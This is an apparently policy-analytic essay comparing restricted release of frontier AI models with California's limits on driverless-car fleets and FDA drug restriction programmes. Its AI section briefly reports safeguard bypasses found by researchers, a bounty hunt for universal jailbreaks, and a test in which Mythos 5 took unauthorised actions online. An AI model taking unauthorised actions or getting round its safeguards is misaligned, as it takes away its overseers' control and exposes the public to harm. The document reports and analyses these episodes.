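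In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that officials were worried about security and computing capacity. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

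About five weeks later, Anthropic announced an expansion twice as large. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this followed several weeks of work with the government, existing partners and the software industry, and that each new organisation would have to meet security requirements. Anthropic did not explain how it had resolved the White House's objections.

The government had more direct control over the first release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The Next Web (2026) reported that officials individually approved about 20 partners. OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but did not want it to become the "long-term default", according to Fortune (2026).

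On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed to release a model like Mythos to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later, it put Fable 5 on general release and said the model's safeguards were robust enough. Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months but had not published a test they had to pass.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

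This is a scope restriction, which can be far more precise than a volume cap. Blocking a random 5% of sessions would stop about 5% of the dangerous ones, whereas the classifiers are meant to catch nearly all of them. The restriction burdens particular users, since Anthropic initially sent most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to the weaker model.

The suspension three days later began as a restriction on foreign nationals. The US government barred them from using either model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it removed access for everyone. An operator that wants to keep serving some users during an emergency needs to be able to identify them beforehand.

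Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw should not force the recall of a model available to hundreds of millions of people. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that other public models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. If so, the withdrawal prevented little harm, because an attacker could switch models. But Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and it covered only what the researchers had demonstrated, not what a skilled attacker might achieve with the same method.

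Before access returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Mythos 5 came back first even though it has fewer safeguards, because the government had approved a limited group of organisations to use it. Fable 5 then returned to users worldwide without first going to a limited group.

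The company has since begun work with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a common scale for judging such flaws. The draft scale is based on how much a flaw adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could discover it. A shared scale could make it easier to decide whether a flaw justifies a patch, a restriction or a withdrawal.

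### Safety, capacity and commercial motives

OpenAI's long-running model is the best evidence that limiting a model to a small group of users gives time to find failures, since limited use revealed problems that testing had missed. Mythos Preview is evidence that limited release can also give defenders a head start. Its users had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by 2 June, but this helped defenders get ahead only where they could also repair the flaws. Anthropic described checking and patching as the new bottleneck.

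Some of the other limits were due to limited capacity. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, API customers, who pay by usage, had full access immediately. Subscribers had access included in their plans, but after two weeks they were due to have to buy credits until the company had enough capacity. A limit meant to reduce danger would have had to apply to API customers too. When the model returned in July, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on it for the first week, after which they again had to pay extra.

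The motives behind the Mythos Preview limit are harder to separate. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic issued a denial but did not directly address that comparison. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much as Fable 5 later did, but Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, which does not suggest it was restricting supply simply to raise revenue.

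Some restrictions could also protect a developer from competition. Wright reports that Anthropic at first secretly made Fable 5 worse at helping to build new AI models. Users accused the company of trying to suppress competitors, and it apologised and made the restriction visible. Secret restrictions also make incidents harder to investigate, because users cannot tell whether a bad answer comes from a fault or a deliberate limit.

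### What outside evaluators could verify

Outside evaluators tested the safeguards of several models. Before Fable 5 launched, testers in a public bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. The UK government's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Many hours of failed attempts are therefore weak evidence unless the testers are as skilled as the likely attackers. After the June suspension, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

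The UK institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for one test, and the model took unauthorised actions online, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. After the Hugging Face incident, the security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its account of events. Two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigated the models' behaviour and published a report.

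These checks did not show whether limiting access had reduced harm. For the long-running model, OpenAI cited no outside review of the replay or of the decision to restore access. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last and how strong they are would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment internally (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing", according to Fortune (2026).

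A limit on access should be easier to verify than a model's alignment. An auditor could compare the list of approved accounts with the company's traffic records to check who used the model and how much. To estimate how the limit affected harm, the auditor would also need to know how many serious failures occurred before and after it took effect, and whether the company changed its monitoring at the same time.

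## Driverless cars: fleet cuts and permit restrictions

Regulators have more experience limiting driverless taxis than AI models. A fleet is easy to count, the company controls every car in it, and in California the company needs state permission to operate. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars may drive without a human, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge passengers for rides.

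### Cruise from expansion to closure

On 10 August 2023 the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city's transportation authority had warned in January about driverless cars that stopped in traffic for anything from minutes to hours. Six days after the vote, the city asked the commission to pause the expansion. According to Fortune, the city objected that Cruise could now grow with "no limitations on geographic area, service hours and fleet size".

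The next night, a Cruise car with a passenger entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire truck on an emergency call. The passenger went to hospital with injuries that were not severe. Cruise said that buildings had hidden the truck until it was very close, and that the truck's path was harder to predict because it had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light. The car braked but could not avoid the collision. Another Cruise car, with nobody inside, collided with a vehicle elsewhere in the city that night.

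On 18 August the DMV announced the cut to 50 cars by day and 150 by night. According to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*, the DMV said the cut would last until it finished its investigation and Cruise took corrective action.

News reports disagreed about whether the cut was compulsory. Fortune wrote that officials had ordered it, while KQED wrote that the DMV had asked for it and Cruise had agreed. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, supports KQED's version. It calls the cut voluntary and explains that at the time of the cut the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. Cruise still had little choice, because the DMV's statement reserved the right to do either.

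On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, knocked them into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. According to the Assembly paper, Cruise lost its permit after claims that it had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. The paper says in some places that the permit was revoked and in others that it was suspended, but the DMV announced an immediate suspension that month.

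Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver. General Motors stopped funding the service in late 2024, and in February 2025 the company announced that its taxis would not return. General Motors still uses the technology in a driver-assistance system for private cars.

### What halving the fleet could have prevented

The DMV had said the cap would last until its investigation ended, so it was probably still in force on 2 October. With half as many cars on the road, a Cruise car was roughly half as likely to be next to that pedestrian at that moment. One crash cannot show whether the cut helped. The cut could not have prevented the dragging itself, because that required a change in how the cars behaved after a collision.

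The same reasoning applies to the fire truck collision. Cruise said its cars encountered emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times in the first seven months of 2023, or about 24,000 times a month. Half the fleet might have had 12,000 encounters a month, each as risky as before. The DMV also allowed three times as many cars at night as by day, although the collision happened at about 10 p.m.

The fleet cut was better suited to reducing street blockages. In August, Cruise cars had also frozen at intersections and got in the way of emergency crews. These failures were frequent and mostly minor, so fewer cars should have meant proportionately fewer blockages. With a smaller fleet, fewer cars could also block the same street at once.

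Capping the number of cars limits exposure imperfectly, because a company can use its remaining cars more intensively. Suppose 300 cars each spend 60% of the night driving. If the company cuts the fleet to 150 and demand keeps each car driving for 90% of the night, total driving falls by only 25%. A regulator that wants to halve exposure would do better to limit miles, or at least to check them.

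### California's rules of April 2026

The case of Pony.ai, another driverless-car company, shows the drawback of having no middle option. One of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021, and the DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit. Federal investigators traced the crash to a rare rounding error that had shut down the driving system. The resulting recall covered three cars, and the investigators accepted the company's repair. The DMV restored the permit by late 2022 but required a human safety driver.

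The DMV gave a similar reason for changing the rules. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), it wrote that its existing powers allowed only a "complete cessation" of driving, and that lesser restrictions would benefit manufacturers while still making them fix problems. It adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026. For companies in commercial service, the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists four restrictions:

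- **Fleet.** The DMV can reduce the number of cars a company uses each day, either everywhere or in a chosen area.
- **Operating conditions.** It can shrink the operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather in which the cars have approval to drive.
- **Hours.** It can shorten the hours of service.
- **Human presence.** It can require a test driver or support worker in the car.

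The DMV can combine these restrictions or devise others. A fleet reduction is a volume cap, while a ban on one type of road is a scope restriction. Shorter hours restrict when the cars may drive and reduce how much they drive.

The DMV can impose a restriction in two ways, depending on how urgent the danger is:

| | Restriction with notice | Immediate restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety test | Unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury | Imminent hazard |
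| Notice to the company | 30 days | None |
| Deadline for requesting a hearing | 10 days, for a hearing before the restriction starts | 5 days |
| Date of the hearing | Before the restriction starts | Within 21 days of the request |
| While the company waits for a decision | The restriction does not start | The restriction stays in force |

The companion rules on testing, the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, define an imminent hazard as an operating condition that creates a substantial likelihood of severe injury unless the company restricts or stops operations before an investigation of the risk can finish. The DMV can therefore act before anyone knows the cause, but the possible injury must be severe. A car that only delays traffic would not normally meet this test.

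In the rules for commercial service, the clause on immediate restrictions refers to a hazard from "testing", apparently because someone copied it from the testing rules. A separate clause lets the DMV act immediately against a hazard from commercial service, so the apparent mistake may have no practical effect.

To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data describing how it has corrected the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied with the data. This reversal criterion is loose because the clause does not specify how many miles the company must drive without a repeat, how quickly the DMV must reply, or whether it should restore service in steps.

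The rules also do little to control a fleet's size before something goes wrong. A company needs approval to add a new area, a new type of road or new operating hours, or to raise its cars' top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. Adding cars is not on the list of changes that need approval. A company could therefore put many more cars on the road without a new application, even though the DMV could later order it to cut its fleet.

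### The incentive to withhold incident data

When a regulator decides on restrictions using a company's own data, the company has a reason to withhold the most damaging parts. In October 2023, Cruise was already under investigation, and the DMV had warned the company that it might lose its permit. Fully disclosing that its car had dragged a pedestrian could have led to the shutdown of Cruise's whole service. The temptation to withhold information can be strong when a regulator has only severe penalties, though this does not establish why Cruise presented the video as it did.

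A simple calculation shows how milder penalties could help. Suppose an honest report costs a company *R*, while concealing an incident costs *S* if the regulator finds out, which happens with probability *q*. Honesty is the cheaper choice when:

*R* < *q* × *S*

If the only penalty is suspension, *R* and *S* are equal and honest reporting never lowers the company's expected loss. If an honest report leads to a restriction that costs the company a tenth as much as a suspension, honest reporting lowers the expected loss whenever the chance of discovery is above 10%. The calculation leaves out criminal penalties, reputation and conscience. It suggests that a regulator should keep its harshest penalty for concealment and have ways to discover incidents without relying on the company.

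The 2026 rules partly achieve this. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information. It can also suspend or restrict a permit with 30 days' notice if the company provides misleading data or fails to answer the DMV's questions.

Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. After a traffic stop, the DMV relies on the company to report its own apparent violation. If the officer doesn't stop the car, the officer must also send the DMV a copy of the notice.

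Companies must record sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision and keep it for three years. This minimum would not have covered the disputed part of the Cruise video, because the dragging came after the impact. The DMV can demand more data, but it first has to know that the data exists.

The rules also require quarterly reports on miles driven, system failures and cars that became stuck in traffic. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV had previously learned about stuck cars only from social media and the news. The mileage reports let the department calculate incidents per mile. Without them, it could not tell whether incidents had risen because the cars had become worse or because there were more of them.

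One provision could still discourage companies from disclosing defects. The DMV can immediately suspend cars whose driving software is under an open federal recall, so a company that promptly reports a defect gives the department grounds to stop its service. The DMV doesn't have to use this power, and companies are more likely to report defects early if the department rarely suspends the cars of those that do.

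### Waymo's return to the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 its cars drove into freeway construction zones, and the company stopped the rides. It then recalled 3,871 vehicles to change their software. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported that the cars had driven past closed ramps. The DMV also imposed a restriction, and Waymo took corrective action. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

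The problem came back about three months later. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways from 11 November, for both testing and passenger rides. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson who blamed "recurring incursions" into active work zones, despite the earlier restriction and repairs. The department called Waymo's freeway driving an imminent hazard, which allowed it to act within days instead of giving 30 days' notice. The public learned of the ban on 17 November, six days after it took effect.

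The ban will last until Waymo gives the DMV enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. It was still in force on 19 November. The DMV has described what the cars must be able to do but has not announced how often they must succeed or how Waymo should test them.

The order applies only in California, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The wider pause was a sensible precaution because a software fault can affect cars in any state.

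### Why the DMV limited roads and not cars

The DMV did not cut Waymo's fleet, although its new powers allowed it to. The company still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. Banning its cars from freeways removes the known danger there and preserves most of the service. Halving the fleet would have eliminated many more rides while allowing half of the freeway driving to continue.

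The incident on US 101 also suggests that the failures were not independent, because three cars made the same mistake at the same closure. A smaller fleet might have sent only one or two cars into it, but even one could kill a road worker.

The ban may create risks of its own. Some passengers who would have taken the freeway will travel on ordinary streets instead, which also have construction zones and emergency vehicles, and have more pedestrians. Collisions there should be less severe because cars usually travel more slowly. Other passengers may drive themselves, and according to Waymo's figures, human drivers crash more often than its cars do.

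Waymo's crash figures are the main argument against the ban. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's comparison over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or deaths. Waymo also pointed out that nobody was hurt on US 101 and that its cars hit nothing.

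Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that the comparison was hard to interpret because Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing. A car on the road today may differ from the cars that drove many of those miles. Reimer also argued that driverless cars will have to be far safer than human drivers if companies want to expand.

A low average crash rate can also hide a serious danger in specific conditions. Suppose freeway construction zones account for 0.1% of a company's miles, and its cars have serious crashes there 100 times as often as human drivers do on average. If its serious crash rate everywhere else is 95% below the human average, its overall rate will still be 85% below. These invented numbers show that Waymo's safety record can be accurate and the DMV's warning justified at the same time.

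The DMV's evidence is also limited, because it consists of a few reported events without a rate. The most useful comparison would be how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter closed construction zones per mile driven on freeways, but neither the department nor the company gave such figures in its statements to the press. People also drive into construction zones, and they may be more dangerous there than a slow-moving Waymo.

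The legal test, however, is whether a severe injury is substantially likely before an investigation can finish, not whether the cars are safer than human drivers. The repeat in November considerably strengthened the DMV's case because it showed that the repair had not worked and that the company's testing had not detected this.

### Testing the next repair

Ordinary driving would be a slow way to test whether the next repair works. Waymo offered public freeway rides for about six months before the May incidents and for a little over three months before the November ones, or roughly one known episode every five months. By the rule of three, the company would need about 14 months without another episode, at the same volume, to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. With half as many cars on the freeway, it would need about 28 months.

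Two episodes are too few to give a reliable rate, and others may not have reached the press. Even so, the calculation explains why a quiet August and September could not show that the first repair had worked. Waymo will need tests that cover many construction zones in a short time, for example in simulation or on a closed course.

Human supervision is another way to collect evidence. According to Sataua, Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. If a car starts to enter a closed lane, the specialist can stop it and the company can still record the mistake. This avoids much of the conflict between reducing exposure to mistakes and learning from them. Supervision works less well for AI models that answer millions of people at once, because humans could review only a small share of the answers before users saw them.

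### When the number of cars is the hazard

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, a total of more than 50 hours. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

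Each car may have acted reasonably by stopping when it was unsure. The danger came from many cars stopping at once in a city whose emergency services needed clear roads, so the number of cars in the affected area was part of the hazard. A low crash rate does not prevent this, and restricting the cars to ordinary streets would not have helped, because that was where they stopped.

Harm in this situation can rise faster than the number of cars, because stalled cars have to wait for help. Suppose *N* cars stall at once and the company's staff can clear *r* of them a minute. The last car waits *N*/*r* minutes and the average wait is about half of that, so the total time for which cars block the road is about:

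*N* × *N*/(2*r*) = *N*<sup>2</sup>/(2*r*)

If 200 cars stall and staff clear four a minute, the last car waits 50 minutes, and together the cars block the road for 5,000 minutes. If 100 cars stall, the last one waits 25 minutes and the total is 1,250 minutes. Halving the fleet therefore cuts the total blocking time by three-quarters. The real pattern in San Francisco was less regular, since some cars may have stopped more than once and others moved off without help. The same arithmetic would apply to AI agents that all pause and wait for human approval after a shared tool fails.

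Doubling the number of staff would halve the total, and software that handles dark traffic lights correctly would prevent most of the stops. Waymo has since updated its cars to handle such blackouts better. A cap is most useful before the company discovers such a fault, because it limits how many cars can fail together, whatever the cause.

California's response focused on communication. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The new rules also let officials declare an area off limits, which gives the company two minutes to tell its cars to leave or avoid it. That order can keep more cars from entering a blocked district, but it cannot move a car that is already stuck.

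The California State Assembly's June 2026 paper lists DMV action against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, so the blackout apparently led to no restriction on Waymo's permit. The DMV can now limit a fleet in one part of a city. It could base the limit on how quickly the company can recover its cars. For example, if staff can clear four cars a minute and the city can tolerate blocked streets for ten minutes, the limit would be 40 cars in any area that could lose power all at once.

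## Medicines kept on sale under restricted access

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has for decades restricted dangerous medicines without banning them, whereas California could not impose partial limits on driverless cars until 2026. The FDA's main tool is the Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme that a manufacturer must run as a condition of selling a drug. Some programmes only inform doctors and patients about a danger, while others restrict who may prescribe, dispense or receive the drug. There were about 75 programmes in late 2014, including 39 of the stricter kind, according to *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, an article for family doctors.

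### How a REMS works

Congress created the REMS in 2007 by adding section 505-1 to the US drug law. This section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, lets the FDA require a REMS when it approves a drug. The FDA can also require one later if it learns of "new safety information" and decides that the drug's benefits would not outweigh its risks without a REMS.

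New safety information can come from a clinical trial, a report of a side effect, a study after approval, a journal article, monitoring data or a new analysis of old data. It must concern a serious risk (such as death, hospital treatment, lasting disability or a birth defect) or the effectiveness of an existing REMS. The law sets no minimum number of cases, but the decision must come from officials at least as senior as those who approve drugs.

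The strict measures are called "elements to assure safe use". The FDA can impose them only on an effective drug that it would otherwise refuse to approve or would withdraw, so the law treats restriction as an alternative to a ban. It lists six:

1. Prescribers must have special training, experience or certification.
2. Pharmacies and clinics that dispense the drug must have certification.
3. Patients may receive the drug only in certain places, such as hospitals.
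4. Whoever dispenses the drug must first see evidence that it is safe to do so, such as a laboratory result.
5. Each patient must undergo monitoring.
6. Each patient must join a registry.

The law also limits how restrictive the measures can be. They must be proportionate to a specific risk listed on the drug's label and must not make the drug unduly hard to get, particularly for people with life-threatening illnesses or in rural areas. The FDA must publish its explanation for the measures within 30 days. Manufacturers may not use the restrictions to keep cheaper generic copies off the market.

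| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer proposes a REMS for a drug already on sale | Usually 120 days after the FDA requires one |
| FDA decides on a proposed REMS or a change to one | Usually 180 days, or 60 for a minor change |
| Manufacturer assesses whether the REMS is meeting its goals | By 18 months, by three years and in the seventh year, plus any other dates in the programme |

The manufacturer can propose adding, changing or removing a measure at any time, and the FDA can require it to propose a change. After three years the FDA can end the scheduled assessments if it finds that the manufacturer is managing the risks adequately. The restrictions themselves continue until someone acts to remove them. The timetable is too slow for an emergency, since 300 days can pass between the FDA's demand for a new programme and its decision.

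A REMS sets conditions for selecting and monitoring patients but doesn't cap volume. Everyone who meets the conditions can have the drug. Use often falls because the extra work deters doctors and patients, but it can rise, as the first of these four cases shows. The FDA handled the pause in Elevidys shipments without a REMS.

| Drug | Main use | Danger | Restriction | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
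| Natalizumab | Multiple sclerosis | Brain infection | Withdrawn in February 2005 | Restricted return in June 2006 |
| Rosiglitazone | Type 2 diabetes | Suspected heart attacks | Restricted in September 2010 | Released from November 2013 |
| Clozapine | Severe schizophrenia | Loss of white blood cells | Blood tests, under a REMS from 2015 | REMS ended in June 2025 |
| Elevidys | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Liver failure | All US shipments paused in July 2025 | Partly resumed days later |

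### Natalizumab's return

When the FDA approved natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, in November 2004, about 1,100 people with multiple sclerosis had taken it for a year or more. According to FDA (2005), no one in the trials before approval had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and often fatal brain infection. By the rule of three, seeing no cases in 1,100 patients rules out only a risk above about 2.7 per 1,000. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in February 2005 after PML appeared in its trials. There were three cases, two of them fatal.

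According to Katz, of the FDA's neurology division, the agency then halted all trials of the drug, and the manufacturer searched its trial records and sought more data, such as brain scans, to look for missed cases. It found none. Yousry and colleagues (2006) examined more than 3,000 patients who had taken the drug and estimated the risk at about one in 1,000 after an average of 18 months of treatment.

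The FDA consulted an advisory committee in March 2006. According to slides on the National Academies website, patients who knew the drug could kill them still strongly favoured its return, and the committee supported them unanimously. In June the FDA allowed sales to resume through a restricted programme called TOUCH, a forerunner of REMS. Only certified providers could prescribe the drug, and only to enrolled patients.

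According to its *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab*, the FDA intended the drug for people with relapsing multiple sclerosis who could not tolerate other treatments or had not responded well to them. They were to take it without other drugs that alter the immune system, because the FDA did not know how such combinations affected the risk. Both infected multiple sclerosis patients had also been taking interferon.

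These conditions did not keep the number of infections low. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* counts 42 cases by March 2010, 372 by June 2013 and 566 by June 2015. It puts the overall risk at 3.96 per 1,000 patients, which implies that about 143,000 people had taken the drug. These figures are worldwide, so they cannot be used to judge how well the American programme worked, but they show that a drug can return under restrictions and still reach far more people than before its withdrawal.

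The later estimate was also about four times that of Yousry and colleagues. This is partly because the risk grows with time on the drug, particularly after two years, and few patients had taken it that long in 2006. The number of patients was therefore a poor measure of exposure, much as the number of tasks is for AI agents.

Better patient selection eventually did more to prevent PML than any plausible cut in volume could have. A common virus causes PML, and a blood test can detect antibodies to the virus. *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* gives a risk of 0.07 per 1,000 for patients without the antibodies. For patients with them, the risk over six years is 17 per 1,000, or 27 per 1,000 if they have previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system.

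If 700 of 1,000 patients have the antibodies, and those 700 have a 1.7% risk of developing PML over six years, about 12 would develop it. Halving the number of patients at random would prevent about six cases, while treating only the 300 without antibodies would prevent nearly all of them. But doctors could not select patients this way when the drug returned, because the FDA did not authorise a test for the antibodies until 2012.

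*New Algorithms Improving PML Risk Stratification in MS Patients Treated With Natalizumab* refined the selection further with data on 1,307 patients at 36 European university hospitals. It used antibody levels and how often patients relapsed to sort them into groups whose risk of PML ranged from less than one in 3,300 to one in 50. Of all the patients, 35 (2.7%) developed PML. This rate is about seven times the worldwide estimate, so the comparison between groups is probably more reliable than the absolute risks.

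### Rosiglitazone and the trial that experts re-examined

Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, was a popular diabetes drug until 2007. That year Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined the results of 42 trials and estimated that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 98%.

A trial called RECORD followed 4,447 patients and reported in 2009 that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone did not increase hospital admissions or deaths from cardiovascular causes overall, although it did increase heart failure. The patients and their doctors knew who was taking the drug, and an FDA reviewer argued that this had biased the recording of heart problems. In September 2010 the FDA restricted rosiglitazone to people who could not control their diabetes with other medicines. On the same day, European regulators recommended suspending its sale.

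The FDA also required GlaxoSmithKline to have independent experts re-examine RECORD. A team at Duke University reviewed the patients' records and reached much the same result as the original investigators. In November 2013 the FDA announced that it would lift the restrictions on prescribing and dispensing, and it ended the remaining programme in December 2015.

The number of US rosiglitazone users fell from roughly 120,000 in October 2010 to about 3,000 in 2013, a drop of more than 97%, although no quota limited how many people could take it. Doctors had been abandoning the drug since 2007, so the restrictions were not the only cause. Few returned to it when the restrictions ended, since other treatments had replaced it.

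Some of the patients who stopped taking rosiglitazone probably switched to pioglitazone, the other drug of its type. In 2011 the FDA warned that taking pioglitazone for more than a year might raise the risk of bladder cancer. The restriction therefore probably moved some people from one suspected danger to another, and nobody has established whether this did more good than harm.

The case supports re-examining the original evidence while a restriction is in force. It also suggests that users may not return after a restriction is lifted. This gives a company a reason to resist an early restriction even when it expects later evidence to clear its product.

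### Clozapine and the harm from restriction

Clozapine can help people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, and doctors also use it to reduce the risk of suicide. It can cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. Under the safety program (REMS) that the FDA approved in 2015, prescribers had to report patients' blood counts before pharmacies could dispense the drug.

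FDA (2025) reports that the risk of severe neutropenia is greatest in the first 18 weeks of clozapine treatment, then falls but never reaches zero. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, cites a study of 6,488 people who took clozapine through the Department of Veterans Affairs between 1999 and 2023. By the third month, severe neutropenia had occurred at a rate of 9.6 per 1,000 patient-years. Because three months is a quarter of a year, that rate corresponds to about 0.24% of patients. The newsletter gives the figure as slightly less than 1%, which would be the risk over a full year at that rate.

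Meanwhile, many people who might have benefited from clozapine were not taking it. Olfson and colleagues (2016) studied patients in Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Among those whose use of services suggested that other drugs had failed, clozapine made up only 5.5% of new antipsychotic treatments. Its other serious side effects and the regular blood tests it needs even without the REMS were part of the reason, but patients and carers told the FDA that the programme sometimes kept them from getting the drug.

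The programme's assessments were poorly suited to detecting this. According to Citeline's *Beyond The REMS*, the FDA and the manufacturers had data on doctors who prescribed clozapine under the REMS. Advisers and patient advocates said the FDA and the manufacturers should also have surveyed doctors who did not prescribe it and patients who did not take it, to find out whether the restrictions were doing harm.

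Suppose a testing rule prevents three deaths from infection but deters 2,000 people from taking the drug, which would have prevented one death among every 400 of them. The rule then leads to five deaths while preventing three. A registry would record the infections but none of the five deaths, because those people never enrolled. An AI company that studied only the users who stayed during a cap would likewise miss any harm to those who left.

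On 19 November 2024, two FDA advisory committees met jointly to consider the programme. In two votes, each 14 to 1, they decided that the REMS was no longer necessary for documenting and verifying blood counts or for teaching doctors about the risk (Healio, 2024). The members generally agreed that doctors should continue to test patients' blood, but they objected to making each supply depend on the paperwork. One adviser, the epidemiologist Sascha Dublin, hoped for a way to support monitoring without a "punitive and technocratic approach", according to PsychiatryOnline.

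Walter Dunn, the psychiatrist who cast both dissenting votes, favoured compulsory monitoring during the first 18 weeks. This would have limited the restriction to the period of greatest danger and spared long-term patients most of the burden.

The FDA based its decision on a review of published research, reports of side effects and several new studies, which together covered 20 years. The agency examined whether the risk had changed since 1989, whether doctors now understood it better, and how often they tested patients' blood. It concluded that the risk remained, but that doctors were more familiar with it and the label was enough to manage it.

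In February 2025 the FDA announced that it no longer expected doctors, pharmacies and patients to take part in the programme (Psychiatric News, *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS*, 2025). It formally ended the programme on 13 June, almost seven months after the vote, and expects access to improve. Researchers will need to follow both severe neutropenia and the number of people starting treatment to test whether ending the programme was safe.

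### Elevidys and a six-day pause

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys muscle. Patients receive a single dose, so pausing shipments protects only those not yet treated. In June 2025 the FDA warned that two boys who could not walk had died of liver failure after treatment. The manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, stopped shipments for patients who could not walk but kept supplying those who could.

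A third patient then died of liver failure after receiving a related experimental treatment. On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, which the FDA said the company refused to do. The Associated Press' *Sarepta shares slide again as drugmaker bows to FDA pressure* reports that forcing a drug off the market can take months or years, so the FDA usually makes an informal request, and companies almost always comply. Sarepta then complied too, pausing all US shipments from the end of 22 July, according to CGTLive (2025).

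On 28 July the FDA recommended that Sarepta resume treating patients who could walk, though one analyst had expected the pause to last three to six months. The agency had concluded that Elevidys did not cause the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil, but it said nothing new about the three deaths that had led to its request. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* called the change scientifically puzzling and suggested that opposition from patients had contributed to it.

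There was still a reasonable case for the narrower restriction, because all three people who died of liver failure had been unable to walk. The direct evidence of danger was therefore limited to that group. But the FDA could have made the same argument on 18 July, and it reversed its decision quickly without showing what evidence had changed its mind.

In November 2025, the FDA turned the pause for patients who cannot walk into a lasting restriction by withdrawing approval for that group. It also added its most prominent type of warning to the label, advised weekly liver tests for at least three months after treatment, and required Sarepta to follow about 200 patients for at least a year.

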